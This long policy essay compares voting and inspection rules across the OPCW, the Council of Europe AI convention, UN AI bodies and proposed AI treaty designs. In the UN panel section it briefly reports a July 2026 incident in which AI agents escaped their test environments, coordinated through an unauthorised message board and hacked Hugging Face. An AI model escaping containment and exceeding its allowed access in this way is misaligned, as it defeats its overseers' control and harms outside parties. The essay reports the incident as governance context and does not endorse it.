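Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *The Organization*, sets up a conference, a council and a secretariat. The Conference of the States Parties is the highest organ. It meets every year, and each state has one vote. If the conference cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance, the chair must wait 24 hours and keep trying, after which the conference can decide by a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting. Because the waiting period is fixed, nobody has to judge whether efforts at consensus are exhausted, a judgment the chair of the plastics talks would have to make.

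The Executive Council has 41 member states and supervises the organisation between the Conference's sessions. It needs 28 votes, two thirds of all its members, to decide a matter of substance, so 14 members can block a decision by abstaining.

The Technical Secretariat consists of the Director-General, the inspectors and the other staff. The Conference appoints the Director-General for four years on the Council's recommendation and may renew the term once. The staff must not take instructions from any government, and governments must not try to influence them.

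The Conference elects Council members for two years, and the convention divides the seats by region. Some seats in each region go "as a rule" to the states with the largest chemical industries.

| Region | Seats | Of which for large chemical industries |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others | 10 | 5 |
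| Asia and Latin America in turn | 1 | none |

The industry seats give the governments with the most to inspect a place on the body that supervises inspections, but the words "as a rule" allow exceptions. In November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat. Poland received 117 votes, Estonia 111 and Russia 46, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. Russia's ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that a single political bloc now held more than a third of the Council, the Russian state outlet Vesti reported. If he is right, the bloc can stop any decision of substance but would need up to 14 other votes to pass one.

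### How a challenge inspection works

Most OPCW inspections are routine visits to sites that governments have declared. A state that suspects another of hiding something can request a challenge inspection at any location on the other's territory. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, sets out the procedure, and an annex on verification adds details.

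1. The requesting state sends its request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time. It must include the information that gave rise to its concern.
2. The Director-General checks immediately that the request contains the required details and, if it doesn't, helps the state to complete it. The convention gives the Director-General no power to reject a complete request as unconvincing.
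3. The Director-General picks the team and notifies the accused state at least 12 hours before the team is due to arrive in the country.
4. The Council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection. It can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, and only by three quarters of all its members. Neither of the two states concerned may vote. Preparations continue while the Council deliberates.
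5. The accused state must let the inspectors in. It may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, for example by covering equipment, and under the annex it has up to 108 hours after the team's arrival to give access to the site.
6. The inspectors report what they found and how far the state cooperated. The report goes to every party, and the Council reviews whether a breach occurred and whether the requesting state abused its right.

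Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, because three quarters of the Council's 41 members is 30.75. The inspection goes ahead if 11 members abstain, stay away or support it. If both states concerned sit on the Council, only 39 members can vote, and nine are enough to protect the inspection if the threshold stays at 31. The convention does not make clear whether the threshold falls to 30, which is three quarters of 39 rounded up. If it does, protecting the inspection takes ten members.

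More usually, an inspection needs a majority vote before it can start. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, at least 30 of the 51 members of the executive council must vote for an on-site inspection, so 22 can prevent one by abstaining. The table shows how both approaches would work in a council of 41.

| Rule | Votes needed | Members who can defeat that vote by not joining it |
|---|---|---|
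| Inspection goes ahead unless three quarters stop it | 31 against | 11 |
| Inspection needs a simple majority to start | 21 in favour | 21 |
| Inspection needs two thirds to start | 28 in favour | 14 |

The difference matters most when many governments prefer not to take sides. When the Council voted in 2002 on whether its Director-General should resign, 17 members voted in favour, 5 voted against and 18 abstained. If members had divided the same way over a challenge inspection, the inspection would have gone ahead, because blocking it would have taken 31 votes. If starting an inspection required a majority of the Council, the 17 supporters would have been four votes short.

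Despite this advantage, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The United States has accused several parties of breaking the convention, including Russia and Iran, but has not used the procedure against them.

Governments have good reasons not to request a challenge inspection. A request has to explain the suspicion, which may reveal how the requesting state learned of it. The accused state can respond by requesting an inspection of one of the requesting state's military sites, which may hold legitimate secrets. The accused state also has about five days between the notice and the deadline for access, which could be enough to remove a small stock, so inspectors might report finding nothing even if the state is guilty. The Council may also consider charging some of the costs to a state that abuses the right to request inspections.

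States that have been attacked have the easier option of inviting the organisation to their own territory. Britain did this in 2018 after a nerve agent attack in Salisbury, and Ukraine has done it since 2024. Such a visit can confirm which chemical an attacker used, but it does not give inspectors access to the laboratory that made it.

No state has requested a challenge inspection in nearly thirty years, and this has probably made the procedure harder to use, because the first state to try it would be making an extraordinary accusation. The possibility of an inspection may have deterred some cheating, though nobody can measure that. The drafters made it very hard for the Council to block an inspection, but they allowed only individual governments, not the Director-General, to request one.

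### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the organisation's first Director-General. In May 2000 the Conference renewed his term by acclamation, a year before it was due to end. On 28 February 2002 the United States, a major contributor to the budget, asked him to resign. It accused him of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and destroying staff morale. Bustani has since said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent his inspectors there while the United States was preparing its case for war.

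ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* (2003) records the two votes that followed.

| Vote in 2002 | For | Against | Abstained | Needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council, 21 March, asking him to resign | 17 | 5 | 18 | 28 of all 41 members | failed |
| Conference, 22 April, dismissing him | 48 | 7 | 43 | 37 of 55 votes cast | passed |

The way each body counted abstentions decided the outcome. In the Council, 17 of the 22 members that voted for or against his dismissal supported it, which would have been enough under the Conference's rule. In the Conference, fewer than half of the 98 states that voted or abstained supported it. The Council's rule would have required at least 66 votes there, so he would have kept his post.

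Bustani took his case to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction because the dismissal was a political decision by its highest organ. The tribunal ruled that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision, even if the motives are political.

In July 2003 the tribunal found that the United States had called the special session correctly and that the Conference had broad powers. But it found the stated reasons for the dismissal "extremely vague", and Bustani had been given no procedure for defending himself before an independent body. It ruled that letting the Conference dismiss a Director-General at will would leave officials "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". It set the decision aside and awarded Bustani his pay up to May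 2005 and 50,000 of the million euros he had sought in moral damages.

The ruling did not reinstate him, as he had not asked for that and the organisation had already replaced him. The tribunal can order compensation for an unfair dismissal, but three years' salary is a small sum to a government that wants a Director-General gone. No one can know how much his successors have kept the case in mind when dealing with large contributors.

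The convention has rules for appointing a Director-General but none for dismissing one. Drafters of a new treaty could close this gap by allowing dismissal only for serious misconduct, after a hearing, and by a vote of two thirds of all members.

### The 2018 vote on naming attackers

Until 2018 the secretariat could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons in Syria, but not who had used them. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint team of the OPCW and the United Nations to identify the attackers. The team concluded that Syrian government forces had carried out three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in late 2017.

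Britain and ten other states then asked for a special session of the OPCW Conference, where no state has a veto. A request needs support from a third of the members, or 65 of 193. Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (2018) reports that more than 64 members supported this one. The session was the first that a state had requested since the one that dismissed Bustani, according to a British government statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018).

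The session opened on 26 June 2018 with 152 states taking part. Even the agenda went to a vote, and was adopted by 98 to 9. OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) lists five amendments to the British draft, from Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi. Each received at most 23 votes in favour and at least 76 against. Russia and China withdrew their rival draft in favour of one from Burundi, which Burundi withdrew after the main vote.

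The Conference adopted the British text on 27 June by 82 votes to 24. It needed 71 of the 106 votes cast. Another 46 states attended the session but did not vote yes or no, and if 18 of them had voted no, the decision would have failed. The opponents included India, South Africa and the Philippines as well as governments that usually side with Russia.

The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) requires the secretariat to "identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria by reporting all information about the origin of the weapons. This permanent task covers only Syria. Elsewhere, the Director-General can help identify attackers if a state investigating an attack on its own territory asks.

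Russia argued that the convention gives the secretariat no power to assign blame, that only the Security Council can do so, and that the Conference was in effect amending the treaty. The last point matters because a single vote against can defeat an amendment under Article XV. Treating the change as an ordinary decision therefore deprived Russia of a veto. Newstalk's *Russia has compared the global chemical weapons watchdog to a sinking ship* (2018) reports the Russian delegation's reaction.

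The objection has some force, because the convention never mentions a standing team to identify attackers, and a government that ratified it in the 1990s could fairly say that it had not expected one. But Article VIII lets the Conference decide "any questions, matters or issues" within the convention's scope, and the tribunal in the Bustani case had already read that power broadly. The verification annex also requires inspectors who investigate an attack to report any information that might help identify the origin of the weapons. The secretariat cannot convict anyone or formally find a state in breach, so the decision did not make it a judge. On balance the majority had the better argument, though a court might have disagreed had one been asked to rule.

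The decision also has no end date. The joint team ended because the Security Council had to renew its mandate and one state could block the renewal. Opponents of the secretariat's mandate would need two thirds of the votes in the Conference to end it.

### Investigations and sanctions in Syria

The new Investigation and Identification Team started work in June 2019. In its first four reports, it attributed the attacks on Ltamenah, Saraqib and Douma to the Syrian air force and the attack on Marea to Islamic State.

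After the first report, in July 2020, the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. The decision needed 28 votes and passed by 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions. Syria did not comply. In April 2021, nine days after the date of the second report, the Conference suspended Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Syria could no longer vote, stand for election to the Council or hold any office, the Oman Observer reported. The organisation could not go much further, because the convention does not allow it to expel a member.

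The suspension was the first of its kind, and Syria kept obstructing the organisation for more than three years afterwards. Bashar al-Assad's government had declared 26 chemical weapons sites when it joined in 2013, but the secretariat had reason to suspect about 100 more. The Council described the whole period as "more than 11 years of obstruction" in OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025). Cooperation began only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024.

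The change shows in the team's fifth report, issued in January (OPCW, 2026), on a chlorine attack on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one gas cylinder, which ruptured about 300 metres from a hospital and injured 35 people whom the team identified by name. The investigators reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and for the first time had full access to the country and to official documents. They cannot compel anyone to hand over evidence, so they had reached their earlier conclusions without the Syrian government's help.

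Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its suspended rights when the Director-General reported that it had completed every step the Council had demanded. In November 2025 the Conference replaced this factual test with a political judgment. OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) lets the Council restore the rights "taking into account any progress made" and states that this sets no precedent.

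Inspectors later found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, which the organisation announced in May 2026. On 9 July the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, in a decision backed by 67 states, according to *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany, 2026). The weapons had not all been destroyed by then, since the Council approved plans that day to destroy part of the newly declared stockpile (Associated Press in Newsday, 2026). The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the Conference in November that the organisation's teams had verified the destruction of 42 bombs in August (*OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026).

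Neither the reports nor the suspension seems to have changed the Assad government's behaviour. But the reports produced a record that courts can use, because the secretariat must pass its evidence to a UN body that prepares criminal cases over the war. The suspension also gave the new government a reason to cooperate, although it already wanted better relations with the West.

### The nuclear agency

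The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons, gives its Director General more initiative. The Director General can ask a state for a special inspection without an accusation from another government. Hans Blix did so in February 1993, after laboratory analysis contradicted North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea refused, and Blix reported the refusal to the Board of Governors, which now has 35 member states. In April the Board referred the case to the Security Council.

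The IAEA Board normally decides by a simple majority of members present and voting. In 2006 it reported Iran to the Security Council by 27 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The OPCW Council's rule requires two thirds of all members, which would be 24 votes on the 35-member IAEA Board, so the 2025 resolution would have failed under that rule.

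The OPCW's Council and Conference can also bring serious cases to the Security Council, but in both systems the outcome depends on the five permanent members. They agreed on sanctions against Iran in 2006. When the nuclear agency's Board reported Syria in 2011 over a suspected secret reactor, the Security Council took no action. A referral is therefore most useful against a state that none of the five will protect, and the same would be true for the proposed AI inspectorates modelled on these agencies.

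### Which powers worked

The secretariat has been most effective where it did not need a government's accusation or a fresh vote before it could act.

The secretariat routinely inspects declared military sites and has usually carried out about 240 inspections of commercial chemical plants a year. It chooses many of the plants itself, partly at random, and gives only a few days' notice. Every country with a sizeable chemical industry receives these visits, so being inspected does not imply suspicion. Routine inspections therefore avoid most of the problems that have deterred states from requesting challenge inspections. However, inspectors see only what governments have declared, and Syria's undeclared bombs stayed hidden until its government changed.

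The OPCW runs its own laboratory near The Hague and certifies others around the world through regular tests. At least two of these designated laboratories must analyse any sample taken off site. For the Kafr Zeita report, the team also used a forensic institute and experts new to the case. A government that disputes a result therefore has to explain why separate laboratories made the same mistake. Without these laboratories, the secretariat would have to rely on the analysis of whichever state was making the accusation.

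If inspectors have doubts about a state's compliance and can't resolve them with that state, the secretariat must inform the Council. The secretariat sends its attribution reports to the Council and the UN Secretary-General without a prior vote on their release, so Russia could dispute the findings on Syria but not keep them from the other members. Deciding how to respond still requires a majority, and the 2020 demand to Syria passed with only one vote to spare.

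No single government can veto the OPCW's budget. The Director-General prepares the draft, the Council submits it and the Conference adopts it, by a two-thirds vote if necessary. The parties to the climate convention have to agree on their secretariat's budget by consensus, so one government can hold it up. At the OPCW's 2021 session, the budget passed by 102 votes to 12, with 18 abstentions, according to The Trench's *OPCW*. With 102 votes in favour, opponents would have needed 52 to stop it.

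A majority can also underfund the organisation. Fernando Arias, then Director-General, told the 2021 session that inflation had eroded the organisation's purchasing power for a decade while its budget stayed frozen. A large contributor can withhold its payments, as Bustani said the United States had threatened to do if he stayed. A member loses its vote only when its arrears reach two full years of contributions, so a government can withhold more than a year's contributions and still vote on the budget.

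## AI talks so far: the Council of Europe and the United Nations

The only binding international treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, whose negotiators drafted it in private. It had not taken effect by November 2025. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a yearly discussion among governments, neither of which can make rules. The UN opened the discussion to every government but did not ask them to agree on a text. No international staff can inspect AI laboratories the way teams from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspect chemical plants.

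### Who negotiated the Council of Europe treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states. It is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU states belong to it. Countries outside Europe can join many of its treaties, including the 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime. In 2019 the Council of Europe set up a committee to study whether AI needed a treaty. The committee concluded that it did, and in 2022 a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence began negotiating one.

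*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a Global Public Policy Institute study that draws partly on interviews, describes the talks in detail. Participants had very different rights.

| Participants | Vote | Place in the drafting group |
|---|---|---|
| 46 member states | yes | yes |
| Observer states, such as the United States | no | yes |
| NGOs, companies and universities | no | no |

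The European Commission negotiated the treaty, usually called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for all 27 EU states. It slowed the talks until those states gave it a mandate in November 2022, because the EU was still writing its own AI Act and did not want the two texts to conflict. Serious negotiation began only in spring 2023. Governments finished the text in March 2024, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May, and it opened for signature that September.

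The Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations. The United States could do so without a vote because the negotiators sought a text everyone could accept and badly wanted the Americans to join.

The members could have voted. The Committee of Ministers can open a treaty for signature by two thirds of the votes cast, if those votes are also a majority of all the members. If all 46 voted, that would take 31 votes. The EU states have 27, so they would have needed four more to force through a text the United States disliked. They would also have needed to agree among themselves, and Hoxtell lists Germany, France, Spain, Ireland and several others as caring more about wide membership than an ambitious text.

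### A drafting group for governments only

An organisation without observer status at the Council of Europe could join the talks only if every member state agreed. As with a non-objection rule, any one of the 46 governments could keep an applicant out. Hoxtell thinks the requirement probably limited the number of NGOs and companies. Still, 68 people from civil society, universities and industry took part.

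Non-state participants faced a bigger restriction after admission. They could attend the plenary meetings, but governments wrote the text in a drafting group that admitted only states. Hoxtell says governments suggested this but doesn't name any. The news site Euractiv reported in January 2023 that the request came from the United States, which did not want to reveal its negotiating positions to outsiders. The Commission also accepted the arrangement.

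Officials said that excluding civil society from the drafting would make the group smaller and faster, and would let governments speak more frankly, since their positions had been leaking. The worry about leaks is reasonable, and even some observers of the plastics talks accept that governments sometimes need privacy. But the exclusion is hard to reconcile with the committee's own terms of reference, which called for meaningful participation by civil society.

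Secrecy also made it hard for NGOs to use the access they had. They could not show the drafting group's papers to their members and supporters. The committee sent them drafts of the treaty but gave them little time to comment, and they often repeated their comments in plenary to make sure governments had taken note.

NGOs still won a few things, including Article 16 of the treaty, which requires governments to assess how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They also got some wording into the explanatory report, a companion document that the European Court of Human Rights could consult when it interprets the treaty.

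### Private companies and national security

The treaty does not automatically cover private companies, and it exempts national security. NGOs had opposed both of these large gaps. Drafting the treaty in a closed group probably had little to do with either.

The negotiators considered two models for companies. Under an opt-out, the treaty would cover private companies unless a government chose to exempt them. Under an opt-in, it would cover only public bodies and companies working for them, and each government would decide whether to apply it to other companies. The Commission wanted the opt-out, which matched the AI Act. The United States said from the beginning that it could accept only the opt-in, because Congress had passed no general law on AI and the Biden administration could do little more than direct federal agencies. Canada, Japan and the UK backed the American position, and it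 prevailed. But the Commission won a requirement that each government state its choice when it ratifies.

NGOs knew about this dispute and publicly argued against the opt-in. They lost because the United States would not have signed otherwise, and a seat in the drafting group would not have changed that. The experience of companies such as Meta, Microsoft and IBM supports this reading, since they were also shut out of the drafting group and got roughly the treaty they wanted with very little lobbying in the meetings. Industry attendance at the plenaries fell considerably after the committee published a consolidated draft in July 2023. By then most companies could see that the treaty would not create direct duties for them.

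The sides were almost reversed on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, reasoning that governments that disrespect human rights, such as China's, would then have to accept limits on their security services to join, and that democracies should not exempt themselves either. NGOs agreed. The Commission refused because EU states had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act and had not given the Commission a mandate to include it in the treaty. Article 3 exempts national security activities, although NGOs secured wording that these are to respect international law.

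The closed group may have mattered more on smaller points, where governments had no fixed position and a good argument might have persuaded them. Closing the group also made it harder for the public to find out who had conceded what.

Hoxtell thinks it highly unlikely that the United States will ratify under the Trump administration. If it does not, the Commission will have given up its model in exchange for only a signature. Alexandra Harrington similarly complains that governments in the plastics talks weaken texts for states that may never ratify them. The Commission's concession may still be worthwhile if it leads Canada, Japan and the UK, which have all signed, to ratify.

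### The treaty's own conference

The convention enters into force after five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. By September 2025 it had 17 signatories, counting the EU as one, the latest being Uruguay. The European Commission proposed in June 2025 that the EU ratify, but the treaty still had fewer than five ratifications when Hoxtell published his study that November. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification would not count toward the three required from members.

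Once the treaty is in force, a conference of the parties will exchange information, consider questions of interpretation, oversee governments' application of the treaty and possibly adopt protocols or amendments. It will have no inspectors. The parties will settle much of the conference's procedure after the treaty enters into force, including how far NGOs and companies can take part, so the first few governments to ratify will have a large say. Any state can join with equal rights, and Hoxtell suggests some may ratify early to get a seat while the parties are still writing the rules.

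That is a good incentive, but five early members could agree on demanding rules for reporting their own compliance, and those rules might put off the larger countries whose membership would matter most.

### The UN scientific panel

The UN began with two non-binding resolutions in 2024. The United States led the first, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. More than 120 states backed it and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote, according to eTrade for all's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. China then sponsored the second, on helping poorer countries gain access to AI. The two rivals supported each other's resolutions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*.

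On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Secretary-General proposes the panel's 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. The panel's main task is to write an annual report assessing existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI.

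The Assembly appointed the first members of the AI panel in February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. AP reported that the list passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. If the Assembly had needed consensus, the American objection would have blocked the appointments.

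Governments also could not remove individual names from the list. Ukraine objected to a Russian expert, Andrei Neznamov, and abstained on the whole list, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). In the UN's Global Mechanism on cyber issues, by contrast, a single objection can keep an organisation out for years.

In September 2026 the AI panel published a brief on a sensitive subject, an incident that July in which AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by a researcher at New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes the brief. The panel's reports inform a discussion, and nothing obliges governments to act on their findings.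 The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, requires parties to base changes to its binding limits on expert assessments.

### The Global Dialogue

Every UN member can take part in the Dialogue on equal terms, and civil society, universities and companies can also join. Its first session took place over two days in Geneva in July 2026, after months of consultations on several continents. The co-chairs were Egriselda López of El Salvador, who also chairs the Global Mechanism, and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia.

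The co-chairs released an 18-page summary of the meeting on 8 September. They wrote it on their own responsibility, so governments did not have to approve the wording and are not bound by it. That was a sensible choice for a first meeting of countries that disagree this much. Negotiating a joint text would have taken up the two days with arguments over disputed wording, and the United States had already said that the Dialogue should not exist. The weakness is that the co-chairs alone judge where governments agree, and a government that dislikes the result can ignore it.

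The summary identifies areas of broad agreement and remaining gaps. Protecting children from harm caused by AI stood out among the recurring themes, according to NYU CIC's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The co-chairs also defended the process, writing that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone".

The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs are supposed to work towards "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. This will be harder without a decision rule. If the understandings are the co-chairs' own, as the summary was, they will carry little more weight than it did. If governments have to agree on them, someone will need to decide what happens when one refuses.

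### The vote of November 2026

In late November the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions and includes every UN member, voted on a Russian draft resolution on AI governance. The draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military uses of AI and addresses support for the panel and the Dialogue. Kommersant reported that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it.

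The UN committee approved the AI governance draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN press release cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Kommersant reports 42 abstentions, which would not change the result. The draft would not have passed under most other rules used at treaty conferences.

| Rule | Yes votes needed | Result with 79 |
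|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of the 136 votes cast | 69 | passes |
| Two thirds of votes cast | 91 | 12 short |
| Three quarters of votes cast | 102 | 23 short |
| Two thirds of all 183 taking part | 122 | 43 short |
| Consensus | no objections | fails |

Russia would have needed 114 yes votes to reach two thirds against 57 no votes, so it would have had to win over 35 of the 47 states that abstained.

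The opponents included most of the countries with leading AI companies outside China. The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. The UK, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, said that the vote showed a lack of consensus. Ireland spoke against the draft on behalf of the EU, which includes France, where Mistral is based. Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Switzerland, Norway and Paraguay were also opposed. If all 27 EU states voted no, these countries account for 36 of the 57 votes. They would also have blocked the draft under the double majority rule of the Montreal Protocol on ozone, because 35 of them are among the roughly 50 parties that the protocol treats as developed.

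Neither EconoTimes nor Kommersant reports how China voted, and China is not among the co-sponsors that Kommersant names. It may have voted yes, since it generally supports a UN role, but that is a guess. Its vote matters because the strongest models come from the United States and China, and if China abstained, the draft passed without the support of either.

Much of the opposition was about procedure, as Canada said directly. The EU objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Of the states that voted no, only the United States and Paraguay had voted against the scientific panel in February. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, called the objections a pretext for delaying important decisions. Mexico voted yes but asked governments to respect the existing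 mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to attend the next Dialogue.

The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December. Even if it adopts the text, the resolution will not bind anyone.

### No treaty negotiation under way

As of early December 2026, no governments are negotiating a binding global treaty on AI safety. The closest thing is the work on autonomous weapons in Geneva, where governments have not yet decided whether the result will be binding.

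Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's annual debate in September, compared with five statements four years earlier. On 23 September France convened the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The Council can impose obligations on every UN member, but the United States can veto any such decision. Michael Kratsios, who spoke for the United States at the meeting, said that talks between governments "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". NYU CIC sees more movement in smaller groups, among coalitions of like-minded states and in a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents.

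The UN General Assembly could start treaty talks without American consent. It did this for the cybercrime treaty in December 2019, by 79 votes to 60 with 33 abstentions. The United States and European governments opposed that decision but joined the negotiations, and five years later the Assembly adopted the treaty without a vote. An AI safety treaty would be a harder case because it would depend far more on the United States, which could refuse to take part.

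## Proposed designs for an AI treaty body

No governments are negotiating a treaty on AI safety, so the most detailed rules for one come from researchers, who rarely cover procedure. The legal scholars Villalobos and Maas point out in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that most proposals for new AI institutions lack a detailed analysis of treaty design. The few that include one differ on which governments should vote, and the most detailed have no rules on observers.

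### Two governments with a veto

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), by four MIRI researchers, proposes a fifteen-article agreement to do this.

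The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer), about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Governments would have to report any run above 10²² FLOP in advance and give international staff access to the training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing, whichever country it was in, so either the United States or China could block it.

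The agreement would have two organs, an Executive Council and a staff called the Coalition Technical Body. The Council, initially just the United States and China, would decide by consensus on policy, the budget and inspections. It would also appoint a Director-General to run the staff, and either member could veto any staff decision. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps this arrangement.

Other parties would have no vote. The Council could invite some of them to its debates and show them sensitive information, but since its decisions require consensus, either the United States or China could keep a country out. Most parties to the treaty would therefore have about the same standing as NGOs under a non-objection rule.

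The Council could also amend the agreement by itself. It would have to send proposed amendments to all parties with an explanation, but the amendments would take effect once the Council agreed to them. According to the commentary, amendments need "substantial support from the parties", but the article does not require this. Two governments could rewrite every article for everyone else, whereas a majority of the ozone treaty's parties can bind the rest only to tighter or looser limits.

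A challenge inspection would need consensus too, so the United States could veto an inspection of an American data centre. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on veto powers in AI governance, warns about this problem in the nuclear regime, where states with a Security Council veto can shield themselves and their allies. Scher and colleagues model their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but omit its rule that an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. They rely instead on the United States and China checking each other, mainly through their intelligence agencies, and require the staff to give both governments everything it collects. That may satisfy those two governments, but a country without satellites or a large spy service would have to trust one of them.

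The staff could halt a training run on its own authority if the run showed worrying capabilities. The Director-General could release detailed information to the public if that seemed necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction, and could immediately change some limits in an emergency. The Council could recall the Director-General without a hearing or stated reasons, only if both members agreed. Under this rule, the United States could not have removed José Bustani from the chemical weapons organisation in 2002 without China's consent.

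The draft has no article on how states join or when the treaty enters into force, so by default it would take effect only after every negotiating state had consented. The main incentive to join is in Article I, which allows only parties to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised.

A state that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give a year's notice and use that year to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it would still be subject to "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware, if there were credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. The threat of such attacks is a far harsher deterrent than the trade bans that kept countries in the Montreal Protocol.

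Few governments would accept such terms unless they were convinced that the danger was extreme. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist yet. They outline six stages leading to an agreement, starting with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders. In the second stage, the two countries would notify each other of large training runs, before any treaty body existed.

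### A council of fifteen

An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would have created a more conventional organisation, the International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), with a conference of all parties, an Executive Council and a secretariat. The draft is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI.

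The Council has 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council always have seats, but no veto, and the conference elects the other ten for two-year terms. Approving an inspection takes a majority, or eight votes. The articles on the Council and on inspections do not bar the accused state from voting. Appointing or recalling the Director-General takes a two-thirds majority.

Article XIV of this treaty separates technical changes from amendments. The secretariat can change definitions and methods of implementation with a majority vote of the Council. Any revision of the main text, its purposes or its voting procedures is an amendment. An amendment needs the support of a third of the parties to be considered (50 of 150, for example), and a single negative vote then defeats it.

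Every party must accept an ordinary amendment, so a government that never responds can hold it up. Amendments that the Council recommends follow a faster route and pass unless a party rejects them within 90 days.

The text does not specify who decides whether a change is technical. A state that disliked a change could argue, as Russia did over chemical weapons in 2018, that it was an amendment, which the state could veto. Under the later draft, this argument would make little difference because the same two governments control both technical changes and amendments.

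The treaty also does not set a majority for decisions in the conference, where each party has one vote, and its article on the agency's organs does not mention observers.

### Votes in proportion to investment

A treaty body can weight votes instead of giving each member one. The International Monetary Fund, for example, allocates votes by a formula based largely on the size of members' economies. According to *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, weighted voting makes it easier to attract powerful states, but it exposes weaker ones to exploitation and tends to lower compliance.

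The survey tentatively attributes America's absence from the International Seabed Authority to the other members' refusal to accept weighted voting. The United States and China both accepted weighted voting at ITER, an international nuclear fusion project, even though the European Union has about 45 per cent of the votes and no other member has more than about 10. But ITER requires unanimity on many important matters, including the budget and new members.

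Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a design for a joint project to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The design is based on Intelsat, the organisation that governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Members would pay for the project and would need its approval to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP anywhere else.

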